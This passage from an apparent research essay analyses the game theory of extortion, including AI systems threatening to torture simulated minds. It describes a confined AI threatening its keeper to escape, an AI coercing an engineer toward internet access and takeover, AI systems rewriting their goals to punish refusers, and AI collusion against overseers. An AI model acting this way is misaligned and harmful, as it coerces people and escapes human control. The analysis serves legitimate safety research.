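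Nash's calculation also applies here. Alice can extract half the difference between the harm, h, and her cost, g. With g at 500 dollars, she gets 4,750 dollars if h is 20 times g, 250 dollars if h is twice g, and nothing if they are equal. If preventing the harm is worth 20,500 dollars to her opponent, she gets all 10,000 dollars he owns, and a worse threat gains her nothing more.

The relevant value of g is the one for the money Alice demands. A rich target may have already paid for its best projects, so by its own values it would lose little by giving up the 1,000 dollars it would spend last. It would then be more willing to meet a modest demand than a poorer target with the same values. But if Bob hates what Alice would do with his money, he loses more than g × D by conceding.

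### What could make suffering cheap to create

An AI system would mostly need computing power to carry out the threat. If digital minds can suffer, a coercer could run them on hardware it already owns, mainly giving up the other work those computers could have done. It would have to design a suffering mind only once, and could then copy the file using almost no resources. It also wouldn't have to get past the target's defenses, which could account for much of the effort of attacking property.

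Copying a mind saves the coercer less than it might seem to. A stored file presumably doesn't suffer, so the coercer would have to run each copy, and running a thousand takes roughly a thousand times as much processing as running one. It is also unclear whether a thousand identical copies having the same experience amount to a thousand times as much suffering. If the target thinks they don't, the coercer would have to threaten to make a wider variety of minds suffer, and those might take more resources to create.

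The most speculative part of this calculation is whether digital minds can suffer, and a target that doubts they can has less reason to give in. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that the minds Alice would create could suffer, and he weighs harms by their probability. Then h is a tenth of what it would be if he were certain. If it would have been 20 times g, it is now twice g, and Bob no longer has a reason to prefer paying Alice 1,000 dollars to letting her spend 500.

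But the same doubt may apply to g. If Bob would have spent his money on creating happy digital minds, he should discount the good it would do by the same 90%, so h is still 20 times g. His doubts weaken the threat only if he would otherwise have spent the money on something he is surer about, such as helping existing people or animals.

### Whether suffering is cheaper than happiness

Cheap computing would also reduce the resources needed to do good. If the target wants to create happiness and can run happy minds with as few resources as the coercer needs to run suffering ones, h and g may rise together. A threat becomes more powerful only if the resources needed to create suffering fall relative to those the target needs to achieve its own goals.

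People disagree about whether a given amount of computing could produce more suffering than happiness. One reason to think it could is that the worst pains seem more intense than the best pleasures, in humans and probably in many other animals. Few people would accept a minute of being burned alive in return for a minute of the greatest pleasure they have ever felt. Happiness may also be more fragile than suffering, since one severe pain can ruin an otherwise good day, but one pleasure rarely makes up for a terrible one.

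However, evolution could explain this difference even if suffering doesn't inherently take fewer resources to produce than pleasure. An injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing within seconds, but a single meal or mating rarely improves them as much, so it makes sense for animals to react more strongly to injuries. The designer of a digital mind wouldn't have to copy this. No known law of physics or computation means that a painful experience takes fewer resources to run than a pleasant one, and a designer might be able to remove the boredom and habituation that limit how long human pleasures last.

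It seems reasonable to start by assuming that creating suffering in designed minds takes the same resources as creating an equal amount of happiness, but this assumption is weak because nobody has built such minds and tested it. There is also no neutral way to decide how much happiness equals a given amount of suffering. Two people could agree on everything a computer does and still disagree about this, so part of the dispute is about values.

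For a target that mainly wants to prevent suffering, the relevant comparison is with how much suffering it could prevent with the same resources, not how much happiness it could produce. Prevention may take far more resources than causing suffering, because the target has to find the suffering and then change the behaviour of whoever is responsible for it, while a coercer only has to run a program. So h could be much larger than g even if suffering and happiness take the same resources to produce, and how much larger depends on the target's moral views.

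### How large a threat a coercer would make

Baumann left open how a coercer would set the size of its threat. He noted that a bigger threat lowers the concession ratio, which helps the coercer, but also lowers the gain ratio, and does not change the threat ratio.

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) had already addressed a similar problem, starting from the observation that a promise costs something when it succeeds and a threat when it fails. Someone who promises more than necessary has to deliver the excess. But if I threaten to blow us both up when a threat of tear gas would have been enough, you will probably still comply, and I lose nothing by exaggerating.

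Large threats are dangerous because they may fail. In Schelling's model, the target has a fixed chance of defying the threat, however large it is. The target may not have heard it, may already have committed itself, or may not have the preferences the threatener assumed. The threatener therefore does best with the smallest threat that would move a target who responds to threats. If the only punishment available is too large, the threatener can threaten a chance of it instead.

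Bob loses 1,000 dollars if he pays and 10,000 if Alice presses her button, so a chance of just over 10% that she will press it is enough to make him pay. Suppose Bob has a 40% chance of refusing regardless. If Alice commits to pressing the button after every refusal, she gains 400 dollars on average. If she commits to pressing it after one refusal in ten, she gains about 580, because each refusal costs her an average of 50 dollars instead of 500. In Schelling's model, a smaller punishment carried out for certain would work just as well. A coercer running digital minds could easily threaten a smaller punishment by running fewer of them.

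The smallest effective threat is to cause just over g × D of harm. That amount depends on what the coercer demands and what the target could have done with it, but not on h. If the same resources can cause ten times as much suffering, a coercer that makes the smallest effective threat needs a tenth of the resources but threatens the same amount of harm.

But when suffering takes few resources to inflict, it does become worthwhile to try threats that will probably fail. In the terms used here, Schelling's condition is that a threat is worth making if the odds of refusal are lower than h / g. If h equals g, Alice needs Bob to be more likely to give in than to refuse. If h is 20 times g, she can expect to gain even if the chance that he will refuse is nearly 95%. If suffering took fewer resources to inflict, there could therefore be many more threats, most of which would fail, even if none of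 them was larger.

This assumes that Alice knows how Bob compares h with g. Schelling points out that if targets differ, a larger threat may make more of them comply. Suppose 10% of the people Alice might threaten would never pay. For the rest, h / g is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 20. She demands 1,000 dollars and punishes every refusal.

| What Alice threatens to spend | Chance that the target pays | Alice's average gain | Average amount spent on suffering |
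|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 395 | 55 |
| 500 | 81% | 715 | 95 |
| 700 | 84% | 721 | 115 |
| 2,000 | 88% | 633 | 245 |
| 5,000 | 89% | 346 | 545 |

These numbers are invented. Alice does best by threatening to spend about 670 dollars, although 100 would be just enough to make a target in the middle of the range pay. Because she doesn't know which kind of target she faces, she threatens most targets with far more harm than she needs to. The 10% who never pay keep her from threatening even more. Without them, her average gain in this example would keep rising with the size of the threat.

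Schelling also considers the cost of being equipped to make the threat. Tear gas is a better choice if it is cheaper than grenades, but if grenades are cheaper, the threatener has a reason to make the larger threat. The same might be true of digital suffering if most of the expense is in designing the first mind, because a large threat would then cost little more than a small one.

A threat may also be carried out by accident. A gun pointed at a burglar may go off before he can surrender, and a guard dog may bite people who aren't trespassing. Someone threatening to set off a grenade in the room they are standing in has a strong reason to worry about this. A coercer that is indifferent to suffering would count only the wasted resources as a loss, so it would have much less reason to keep its threat small or to guard against accidents.

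## Judging which agents are vulnerable through their values

Alice has leverage over Bob because he abhors her sheds. But caring about something does not by itself make an agent vulnerable to coercion. A coercer can damage some things far more easily than others, and an agent may care about something without changing its behaviour when someone threatens it.

### The 2010 exchange

In February 2010, LessWrong users discussed a thought experiment about an AI whose makers confine it to one computer. The AI tells its keeper that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. One participant thought this pointed to a wider problem for a friendly AI, meaning one that shares human values, in any conflict with an AI that doesn't. The unfriendly AI could threaten to torture simulated people, whom the friendly AI would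 care about. The friendly AI would have no similar threat to make against a paperclip maximiser, which wants only as many paperclips as possible. The participant compared this to a negotiation in which one side holds 100 hostages and the other holds 1.

Someone replied that you can threaten a paperclip maximiser by refusing to make a paperclip. The coercer needs only two options, one worse for the maximiser, and can choose between them based on whether the maximiser cooperates. But this is a threat only if the coercer would otherwise have made the paperclips, and a friendly AI probably had no plans to.

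Paperclips and human welfare have no common scale, as Nash's point about utility functions shows. One objection to the hostage comparison is that it therefore makes no sense to say one side can lose more than the other, and that each party in bargaining only considers whether a deal is better than its best alternative. But we can restate the comparison in terms of how much of a resource they both use each side would give up to prevent the worst thing its opponent could do within its own territory. A friendly AI might give up most of its resources, while a paperclip maximiser might give up nothing because its opponent may be unable to reduce the number of paperclips from there.

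Another reply was that a wise agent of either kind would ignore threats and listen only to offers. If this policy works, it protects both the friendly AI and the maximiser. But a coercer may misjudge its target and carry out a threat that was never going to succeed. The maximiser would then lose some paperclips, while the friendly AI would have failed to prevent torture.

### What a coercer can do at home

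If a coercer makes a paperclip and then melts it, a paperclip maximiser is no worse off than before, so the coercer would have to invade the maximiser's territory to do real damage. To harm an agent that cares about suffering, it could simulate torture without invading.

The reason for this difference is that, for a paperclip maximiser, the worst thing that can happen to a region of space is that it contains no paperclips, and most regions contain none already. For someone who hates suffering, an empty region is harmless and a region full of suffering minds is terrible. We can write the most harm a coercer can do from home, by the target's values, as:

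value of what the coercer's territory would have contained anyway − value of the worst thing the coercer could put there

For the paperclip maximiser, both terms are usually zero. For Bob, the second can be hugely negative.

Small changes to a paperclip maximiser's goal can make it more vulnerable to threats. If it wants paperclips to make up as large a share as possible of all metal objects, Alice could hurt it by making staples in her own garage. A maximiser might also regard a bent paperclip as too spoiled to count towards its total but too much like a paperclip to melt down. Warehouses full of bent paperclips might then be its equivalent of torture.

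Vulnerability also depends on when an agent counts what it values. A maximiser that counts only the paperclips at the end of the universe would lose little if someone melted a few today, because it could reuse the metal. One that counts how long each paperclip exists would gain from a coercer that made a billion paperclips to hold for ransom, and might prolong the negotiations for as long as it could.

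A coercer can also hurt an ordinary paperclip maximiser without leaving its own territory. If the maximiser expects to take over that territory one day, the coercer can threaten to waste the energy and materials there first. But the maximiser can't lose more this way than it expected to gain by taking over. The same threat would work against nearly any agent with ambitions to expand, so this vulnerability has little to do with valuing paperclips.

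### A test with four conditions

These arguments suggest that a coercer can expect to extract something by threatening an agent's values only if:

1. some state of the world is worse for the agent than the baseline;
2. the coercer can produce that state without overcoming the agent's defences;
3. by the agent's own values, the harm outweighs what it would lose by conceding;
4. the agent's behaviour responds to threats.

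Nearly every agent that wants something could end up below its baseline, so that condition rules out fewer cases than the requirement that the coercer can get the agent there without a fight. A coercer can sometimes fight through defences, as kidnappers do when they get past guards, but the threat then takes more resources. Whether the harm outweighs the concession depends on how h × c compares with g × D.

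Whether an agent responds to threats depends on how it makes decisions as well as on what it values, so one agent could give in to a threat that another with identical values would ignore. An agent that meets every other condition for vulnerability but does not respond to threats is a poor target for extortion. However, it would still suffer the full harm if a coercer threatened it by mistake and then followed through.

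The table applies the test to seven kinds of agent. A classical utilitarian wants to maximize total happiness minus total suffering. A suffering-focused agent prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness. An agent with bounded utility has a limit on how good or bad it can consider any outcome.

| Agent | Is some state worse than the baseline? | Can a coercer produce it from home? | Does the harm outweigh conceding? | Does it respond to threats? |
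|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Yes, fewer paperclips | Usually not | Rarely, as a coercer can do little harm from home | Depends on its policy |
| Classical utilitarian | Yes, more suffering or less happiness | Yes | Depends on the demand and on h / g | Depends on its policy |
| Suffering-focused agent | Yes, more suffering | Yes | Often, unless it has very good ways to prevent suffering | Depends on its policy |
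| Agent with bounded utility | Yes, down to a limit | Depends on what it values | Sometimes, but larger threats add little | Depends on its policy |
| Agent with constraints against complicity | Yes, if it also cares about outcomes | Yes | Often, but it may not decide on this basis | Not if complying would break a constraint |
| Selfish agent | Yes, its own pain or death | Only if it cares about copies of itself | Often, if the coercer can reach it | Usually |
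| AI acting for people | Yes, whatever those people abhor | Usually | Depends on their moral views | Depends on who decides |

### Whether happiness can make up for the harm

A classical utilitarian seems able to resist such threats by refusing the coercer's demand, keeping its resources, and using them to create enough happiness to outweigh whatever suffering the coercer causes.

Suppose Bob would spend all his money on creating happy digital minds, and a dollar buys as much happiness as suffering, so h equals g. Alice demands 1,000 dollars and threatens to spend 500 dollars on creating suffering if he refuses. Refusing is better, because even if Alice follows through, the happiness Bob can create with the 1,000 dollars he keeps outweighs the suffering two to one.

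However, Bob would have created that happiness even if Alice had never threatened him. Refusing still leaves the world 500 dollars' worth of welfare below the baseline, and the argument shows only that paying would have been worse.

The argument also fails if the demand is small enough. If Alice asks for 400 dollars, Bob loses less by paying than by letting her spend 500 dollars on suffering. A much richer coercer could threaten to spend 50,000 dollars on suffering and demand all 10,000 dollars Bob owns, which couldn't create nearly enough happiness to make up for the suffering.

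These threats would be unattractive to Alice because she would have to be at least 56% sure that Bob would pay the 400 dollars, and at least 83% sure that he would hand over everything in the larger case. As long as h equals g, a threat can persuade a classical utilitarian to pay only if the coercer risks more than it stands to gain. This protection disappears if suffering takes fewer resources to create than happiness. When h is 20 times g, as in the original example, even a classical utilitarian does better by paying.

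Some people would reject this reply whatever the numbers were, because the happy minds and the suffering minds are different individuals, and making someone else happy doesn't help the animals in the shed. A suffering-focused agent might agree, or might think it takes a great deal of happiness to compensate for suffering.

A suffering-focused agent can still use a version of the argument if it has good enough ways to prevent suffering. If a thousand dollars would spare more animals from pain than Alice could put in her sheds for 500, the agent should spend the money on sparing them instead of paying her. It becomes more vulnerable as these opportunities run out. If the only suffering left came from carried-out threats, the agent would have little use for its resources except to prevent those threats from being carried out, so it would have strong reason to hand them over.

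### Limits on how much an agent cares

If Bob's concern about sheds levels off, so that each new shed adds half as much harm as the one before, Alice would gain almost nothing by threatening to build more than a few. This limit on his concern also protects Bob from someone who tries to make up for a very implausible threat by making it enormous.

But a limit that makes large threats pointless still leaves small ones effective, since even one shed matters a great deal to Bob. Limits can even make an agent more willing to concede, because the value it gets from its own projects may level off too. This happens to a rich target that has already paid for its best projects.

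An agent near the bottom of its scale is in the opposite position. If the world already seems almost as bad as possible to Bob, another shed makes little difference to him, and Alice can't get much by threatening to build one. But he would also do very little to stop her from building one for some other reason.

### Constraints and moral blackmail

Some agents won't do certain things even when refusing leads to a worse outcome. In a well-known case that the British philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1973, Jim meets a captain in South America who is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim declines, all twenty will die.

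A utilitarian would say Jim should obviously shoot. Williams thought this was probably the right answer, but he objected to the reasoning. If Jim is just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, it hardly matters that the captain would be the one killing the twenty. Williams argued that this threatens Jim's integrity, because a utilitarian must be ready to drop even the commitments that matter most to him whenever other people's projects change the calculation.

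The captain isn't extorting Jim, because he was going to have the captives shot anyway. Suppose instead that the captain heard Jim was coming and seized twenty villagers purely to make Jim kill one. Philosophers call this moral blackmail, which means arranging someone's circumstances so that it would be wrong for them to do anything except what the blackmailer wants. The captain has no reason to seize the villagers if he knows that Jim would never kill an innocent person. If Jim would never do so but the captain doesn't know it, he may seize them and have all twenty shot.

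Jim's constraint against killing also doesn't stop the captain from asking for money, because Jim can pay a ransom without breaking it. Most coercers who want resources will ask for them directly, so a constraint protects an agent from this kind of extortion only if it forbids giving things to people who make threats. A constraint that broad is very close to a general policy of refusing.

The wording of a constraint can also matter. If Jim's rules only forbid him to do certain things himself, nobody can force him to break one, because he can always keep them all by doing nothing. But if he must never let anyone in his care come to harm, a coercer can make complying the only way to keep that rule. An AI system with a strict duty to protect certain people may therefore be easier to extort than one with a strict rule against harming them.

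Many people who accept constraints think we may break them when enough is at stake. Jim might refuse to kill one person to save twenty, but agree to do so to save a million. This protects him against a coercer that can threaten only twenty people. But a coercer that knows his threshold and can create suffering minds with few resources may just make a larger threat. If that threat failed and the coercer carried it out, the result could be far worse than if Jim had been easier to persuade.

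### Selfish agents and copies

A selfish agent wouldn't care about Alice's sheds, or about anyone suffering in a distant computer. To hurt it, a coercer normally has to reach its body, hardware or property, all of which it can defend. This makes it a poor target for most value-targeted threats, although it would respond readily to ordinary threats against itself or its property.

The exception is an agent that cares about copies of itself. The keeper in the 2010 thought experiment might be quite selfish and still dread a million copies of himself being tortured. The AI then says it has put the copies in exactly his situation and asks how sure he is that he isn't one of them. If he might be a copy, he has a selfish reason to worry about what happens to them.

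Several participants pointed out that this threat would be hard to carry out against a human, because an AI that knew its keeper only through a text terminal would have nowhere near enough information to reproduce him. Copying an AI system may be much easier, since anyone who stole its files might be able to run it. But the threat would work only on a system that minded what happened to its copies, and many possible systems wouldn't.

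Bob could try to become safer by learning not to care about the animals, but this would help only if Alice found out and believed it. If she thought there was even a small chance he still cared, and making the threat took almost no effort, she might threaten him anyway. It would also be a strange solution, because by the same reasoning he should stop caring about anyone he couldn't personally protect, and things far away are usually the hardest to defend. If Alice did build a shed, the animals would suffer just as much whether or not Bob cared.

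### An AI that acts for people

An AI system working on behalf of people inherits their vulnerabilities. Those people can suffer and die, as a selfish agent can. Many of them also care about strangers and animals, and some care about digital minds. A coercer could choose whichever of these targets was easiest to threaten.

How much the system would concede depends partly on who makes the decision. If it passes every demand on to the people it serves, the coercer has to persuade them rather than the system. They may take longer to decide, disagree with each other, and find it harder to judge whether the threat is real. If the system decides for itself, it has to estimate how much they would give up to prevent the harm. It could overestimate this and give away resources they would rather have kept, or underestimate it and refuse, allowing a harm they would have given up almost anything to prevent.

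An AI system can sincerely try to do what its users want and still make either mistake. So a system that understands human values thoroughly might avoid some losses that an equally well-intentioned system with less understanding would have.

### Uncertainty about one's own values

Judging which agents are vulnerable is difficult partly because people often don't know what they value. Someone certain that classical utilitarianism was correct could dismiss many threats of simulated torture, at least if h was close to g, but this is harder for someone who thinks a suffering-focused view might be correct.

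Suppose Bob gives a 90% chance to classical utilitarianism, on which h equals g, and a 10% chance to a suffering-focused view, on which h is 20 times g. If he averages the two, h is 2.9 times g. He should pay 1,000 dollars to stop Alice from spending 500 once h reaches twice g, so he pays, although he is 90% confident in a view on which he should refuse. A chance of just over 5% for the suffering-focused view would have been enough.

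The averaging assumes that a dollar Bob keeps does the same amount of good on both views, and it isn't clear what would justify this. Comparing value across two moral theories raises much the same problem as comparing two agents' utilities, and a different choice of scale could reverse the result. Bob could avoid the comparison by acting on whichever view he finds most likely. He would then refuse, but he would have to ignore a view that he thinks might well be true.

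In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of points where an intruder could try to get in. Uncertainty similarly gives an agent a larger attack surface, because a coercer can look for the view on which its threat would be most effective. If Bob gives some weight to the welfare of insects, the dignity of the dead and the preservation of wilderness, Alice can threaten any of them.

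Uncertainty also weakens individual threats, just as doubts about digital minds do. It would protect Bob reasonably well if threats came at random, but Alice chooses her threats and can look for one where the possible harm is so great that even a small chance of it is enough to sway him.

I wouldn't put too much weight on this as a source of vulnerability, though. The target often knows that the threatened outcome is terrible but doesn't know how to discourage threats without causing too many of them to end in harm, and becoming certain about ethics wouldn't solve that problem.

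### Values shared with others

Baumann argues in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that coercers will look for the target they judge most vulnerable, and that an agent's vulnerability depends partly on how far its values overlap with those of other powerful agents. For this overlap to matter, the other agents only need to object to the particular thing being threatened.

The most direct protection against a threat is a coercer who dislikes carrying it out. If Alice has some sympathy for animals and would pay 300 dollars not to have a shed on her land, building one costs her 800 dollars in total instead of 500. She then needs a 44% chance that Bob will pay, rather than 33%, for the threat to be worth making.

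A powerful third party can make more difference. Carol, a neighbour who also hates animal suffering, could deter Alice much as Bob's button did. If Carol would destroy 2,000 dollars of Alice's money in response to a shed, Alice would have to be about 71% sure that Bob would pay, even if she had no sympathy for animals.

Carol may not help Bob if he abhors something that bothers nobody else, because she would have no stake in the outcome. Baumann suggests that disapproval of extortion itself is especially valuable because it can protect people whose values others don't share. That disapproval may not extend to retaliatory threats, but disapproval of the outcome can, because Carol would object to a shed full of suffering animals whatever Alice's reason for building it.

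This gives people some reason to spread their values, but Baumann considers it a weak one. If more agents come to care about something, coercers have more reason to threaten it.

Sharing values with the coercer can also make a target more vulnerable, because the coercer may already be doing something the target wants it to continue. Suppose Alice runs an animal sanctuary that costs her 500 dollars a year and is worth 600 to her. Bob would give up everything he has to keep it open. If she closed it, she would save 500 dollars and lose something worth 600, so carrying out a threat to close it would cost her only 100, compared with at least 500 for the threat to build a shed. Her sympathy for animals raises the cost to her of hurting them, but it also leads her to run a sanctuary that she can threaten to close.

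Having several people share the threatened value may help or hurt them. Baumann imagines that Alice's original button destroys 1,000 dollars belonging to each of ten people, instead of 10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten don't coordinate, she may be able to threaten them one at a time. If they would all retaliate for an attack on any of them, she has less to gain from each victim and just as much to lose. If she makes demands of all ten at once, each may refuse to pay in the hope that the others will.

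If all ten people abhor the shed, Alice also can't punish one for refusing without punishing the nine who paid. Each therefore has less reason to pay unless they trust the others to pay too. Baumann wonders whether an advanced AI could protect itself by splitting into many agents with the same values, but he isn't confident this would work and thinks it might be better for separate agents to join together.

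## Judging whether a threat would be believed and carried out

The calculations so far mostly assumed that Alice would press her button if Bob refused to pay. But once he has refused, pressing it would cost her 500 dollars and gain her nothing, so she won't press it if she considers only what happens from then on. Bob can predict this and keep his money, and if Alice can predict that he will, she has no reason to threaten him.

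This is the credibility problem. Game theorists call a set of strategies subgame perfect if every player would still want to follow its strategy at any point the game could reach. Alice's threat fails this test, so players who reason this way and meet only once would neither believe such threats nor carry them out.

People don't always reason this way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people usually turn down very unfair ones. In effect, they give up money to carry out a threat that has already failed. An AI system that learned from human behaviour, or from competing with other agents, might pick up the same habit.

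Ellsberg listed four ways a coercer can try to make its threat more believable. It can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it would lose if it backed down, leave the victim unsure what the rational choice would be, or appear irrational. He added that some coercers, such as Hitler, really are irrational.

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, rejects the common claim that a threat is credible only if carrying it out would hurt the opponent more than the threatener. Suppose pressing Alice's button would cost her 5,000 dollars and Bob only 4,000. If something forces her to press it when he refuses, he still does better to pay the 1,000 dollars she demands. The threat would be reckless for Alice, because Baumann's threat ratio would be below 1, but Bob would have good reason to believe it.

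### How likely follow-through has to be

The follow-through probability (s) is Bob's estimate of the chance that Alice will press the button if he refuses. Paying costs him D, and refusing costs him s × H on average. In the game Ellsberg described, the target therefore does better to concede when

s > D / H

If Alice demands 1,000 dollars and threatens a harm of 10,000, this threshold is 10%, so Bob might be fairly sure that she is bluffing and still have reason to pay. Doubts about whether digital minds can suffer would lower H and so raise the threshold.

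Alice's threshold depends on the concession probability (q). If she punishes every refusal, she gains from making threats when

q > c / (D + c)

This is one third if pressing the button costs her $500, and about 5% if it costs $50. Suppose she could threaten 100 people like Bob, and only ten would pay.

| Cost to Alice of each punishment | Share of targets that must pay | Her result if she threatens all 100 | Threats she would carry out |
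|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33% | loses 35,000 | 90, so she makes no threats |
| 50 | 5% | gains 5,500 | 90 |
| 50, and each victim makes her lose another 2,000 | 67% | loses 174,500 | 90, so she makes no threats |

In the second row, Alice causes harm that her victims value at $900,000 to gain $5,500. Payments from a few frightened targets are enough to cover the expense of punishing all the rest. The third row shows that her profit depends on the victims being unable to retaliate. Cheaper computing would reduce what Alice spends on causing the harm, but not what she would lose to retaliation.

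If Alice is bluffing, she loses nothing when Bob refuses, so she can gain from a threat even if he is very unlikely to give in. But if other coercers bluff too, and only one in twenty of the threats Bob receives is serious, s is 5% when he can't tell them apart, and he should ignore them all. The serious coercer then carries out its threat, although Bob would have given in if he had known that threat was serious. Bluffing can therefore lead to more harm even though the bluffers do none themselves.

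### Reputation

Pressing the button after a refusal may be worthwhile if future targets hear about it, since one extra concession of 1,000 dollars would more than cover the 500 dollars that Alice spends. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat makes later ones more credible, while backing down makes them less credible. But carrying out a threat also shows that the coercer is willing to be very uncooperative, which may put off potential trading partners. Baumann expects the overall effect to be bad for the coercer in most cases, though he is far from sure.

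Reputation also works only under certain conditions. *Conditional Recall* (2025) mentions accurate monitoring (others must see what the coercer did) and patient players (the coercer must care enough about later encounters).

For AI systems, both conditions could be hard to meet when the stakes are highest. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers a world in which the stakes keep rising. Most agents would want to seem reliable while little was at stake, whatever they planned to do later, so others could learn little from their early behaviour. A side that might eliminate the others would also expect fewer future encounters where a reputation could help. A reader of the post replied that if early honesty proved so little, fewer agents would bother with it, which would make it better evidence when it did occur.

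Developers can retrain an AI system, so last year's version may be a poor guide to how this year's will behave. But thousands of copies of the same system might share one reputation, and if one copy carried out a threat, threats from all of them could become more believable. Overall, reputation seems unlikely to make threats more believable from AI systems than from people, at least for the largest threats.

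### Carrying out part of the threat

Alice could build one small shed before Bob decides. This would show that she can build sheds and is prepared to waste money on them. But having spent 50 dollars gives her no more reason to spend the other 450 if he refuses.

Dividing up the demand as well would help her more. Suppose she asks for 100 dollars ten times, and each time threatens to build a shed that costs 50 dollars if Bob refuses. If he refuses the first demand, building the shed could be worth it to show him what to expect the next nine times. By the tenth demand, there are no later payments to gain by building it, so Bob again has reason to doubt that she would. If both of them know from the start which demand will be the last, Bob can reason backwards from it and doubt the earlier threats too.

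Carrying out a small part of a threat to show that it is serious would probably be easier for an AI system than for most human coercers. A kidnapper with one hostage can't partly carry out a threat to kill, but a system running digital minds could choose how many to make suffer and for how long. Unlike the other ways of making a threat believable, this one causes some suffering even if the target then gives in.

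A coercer can't use this method if it can do the harm only long after the conflict ends. In one of Baumann's more speculative examples, an AI system asks an engineer to connect it to the internet. It says that if he refuses, it will find another way to take over the world and then kill him. Once it had taken over, it would gain nothing by killing him, and it is unclear how it could convince him beforehand that it would do so anyway.

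### Handing the decision to something else

Alice could give the button to someone who will press it whenever a target refuses. Economists call this strategic delegation, appointing an agent whose incentives differ from one's own. As *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* explains, a manager whose only job is to keep a company in the market may fight off a new competitor even when the owner, who cares about profits, would give way.

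A simple machine can also make a threat credible. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union presumably built a system that could launch nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings, with very little human involvement. According to the post, Soviet authorities hardly mentioned it to outsiders, which must have limited its value as a deterrent. Automatic systems also rely on their designers to foresee what might trigger them, and misread signals, including some caused by unusual weather, have almost led to nuclear launches.

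AI systems might be much better than people at making threats believable. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code. People can rarely bind themselves this way. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks us to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been able to commit to it.

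An AI system might also change its own goals so that it wanted to punish anyone who refused. Its threats would then be credible without any further commitment, because it would no longer see punishment as a waste. But a system that had been indifferent to suffering would now want some of its opponents to suffer, and it might not be able to change back. If it had misjudged who would give in, it would also have removed its main reason to stop punishing them.

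Bob still has to be able to see what Alice has done. If she claims to have given the button to a ruthless delegate, he may suspect that the delegate has secret orders to back down. The post cites Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's point that committing a delegate to its new incentives must itself be credible. For an AI delegate, one possible solution is to train it for a single negotiation while the other side watches. But carrying out the delegate's decisions may then require a more capable system whose intentions are just as hard to check.

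Human institutions mostly refuse to help make threats credible. A kidnapper, for example, can't have a lawyer draw up an enforceable contract that obliges him to kill his hostages. Targets have little reason to help either, because they may be safer if they never verify the threat. The post therefore expects AI systems to find it much easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. Simple commitment devices are an exception, because they may be too crude to represent a complicated trade agreement but are well suited to destroying things.

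### Programs that can read each other

Two programs might be able to prove their intentions by showing each other their source code. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. He proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program. He called this a program equilibrium.

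A coercer could use readable code in the same way. If Bob can read Alice's program, which builds a shed whenever he refuses, and is sure it will run, s is 100%. But Bob could also have a program that never pays, and Alice could read it.

People have tried simple versions of this. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma after receiving each other's source code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top programs ignored it. A later tournament instead gave each program a safe way to simulate its opponent. The paper's own game replaces code with strategies written in ordinary prose, which a language model interprets.

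Language models have made the original version more practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote Python programs for games such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program received its opponent's code as an input. The models wrote programs that parsed this code and adapted to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that studies of this kind have found deception as well as cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) advances the theory by giving machine-checked foundations for games between programs with limited computing resources. It focuses mainly on the risk that AI systems might collude against the people overseeing them.

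A large neural network is much harder to read than a short Python program. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares the problem to predicting a nematode worm's behavior from a map of its 302 neurons, which researchers mostly can't do even though their own brains have billions of neurons. Humans share an evolutionary history and are strongly adapted to dealing with one another, so AI systems trained in very different ways might be worse than we are at judging each other's honesty.

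One reader suggested that neural networks could test each other even if they couldn't interpret each other. Alice's system could hand over a copy of itself, and Bob's could run it through invented situations to see how it reacted to a refusal. This might work, but Bob's system would need to know that the copy was genuine and that the copy couldn't tell a test from a real negotiation. Someone might also change the original after the inspection, or connect it to equipment that ignores its decisions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says that agents may find it impractical to reveal their strategies or code at all. An AI system might avoid showing dangerous rivals how it works, since they could look for weaknesses.

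AI systems may eventually have much stronger ways to commit themselves than people do, but this is far from certain, and early systems could be very capable without having them. Unfortunately, the simplest commitment devices might come first, and those are the best suited to threats.

### What happens when one side can look ahead

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other before choosing. If the only obstacle to cooperation is that the first player doesn't trust the second, and simulation uses up little enough payoff, this transparency makes possible an outcome that is better for both. In other games, simulation can benefit either player and harm the other, or harm both.

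A follow-up, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), describes a situation closer to extortion. Suppose Bob moves first and Alice sees his choice before she responds. Bob can also simulate Alice to learn how she would respond to each choice. Alice can then adopt a policy of choosing the response that is worst for Bob unless he does what she wants. This makes the choice she wants look better to him than his alternatives, without Alice having to offer him anything more for it.

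In such games, the paper proves that Alice can push Bob down to his maxmin value, which is the most he could guarantee himself whatever she did. But Bob then gains nothing by simulating her, so he has no reason to do it, and her policy can't influence him if he doesn't. This formal result resembles the case of the target who would rather not hear how serious the coercer is, and it gives some support to the idea that threats are harder to communicate than offers.

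The result assumes that Bob can choose whether to look. He may learn about Alice's device anyway, for example if she builds it in plain sight or a third party tells him.

### Why capable agents might carry out threats

Suppose Alice can credibly bind herself to press the button after any refusal. She would still prefer not to threaten someone who is going to refuse. If she and Bob are both very capable, it may seem odd that she would ever threaten him and be refused.

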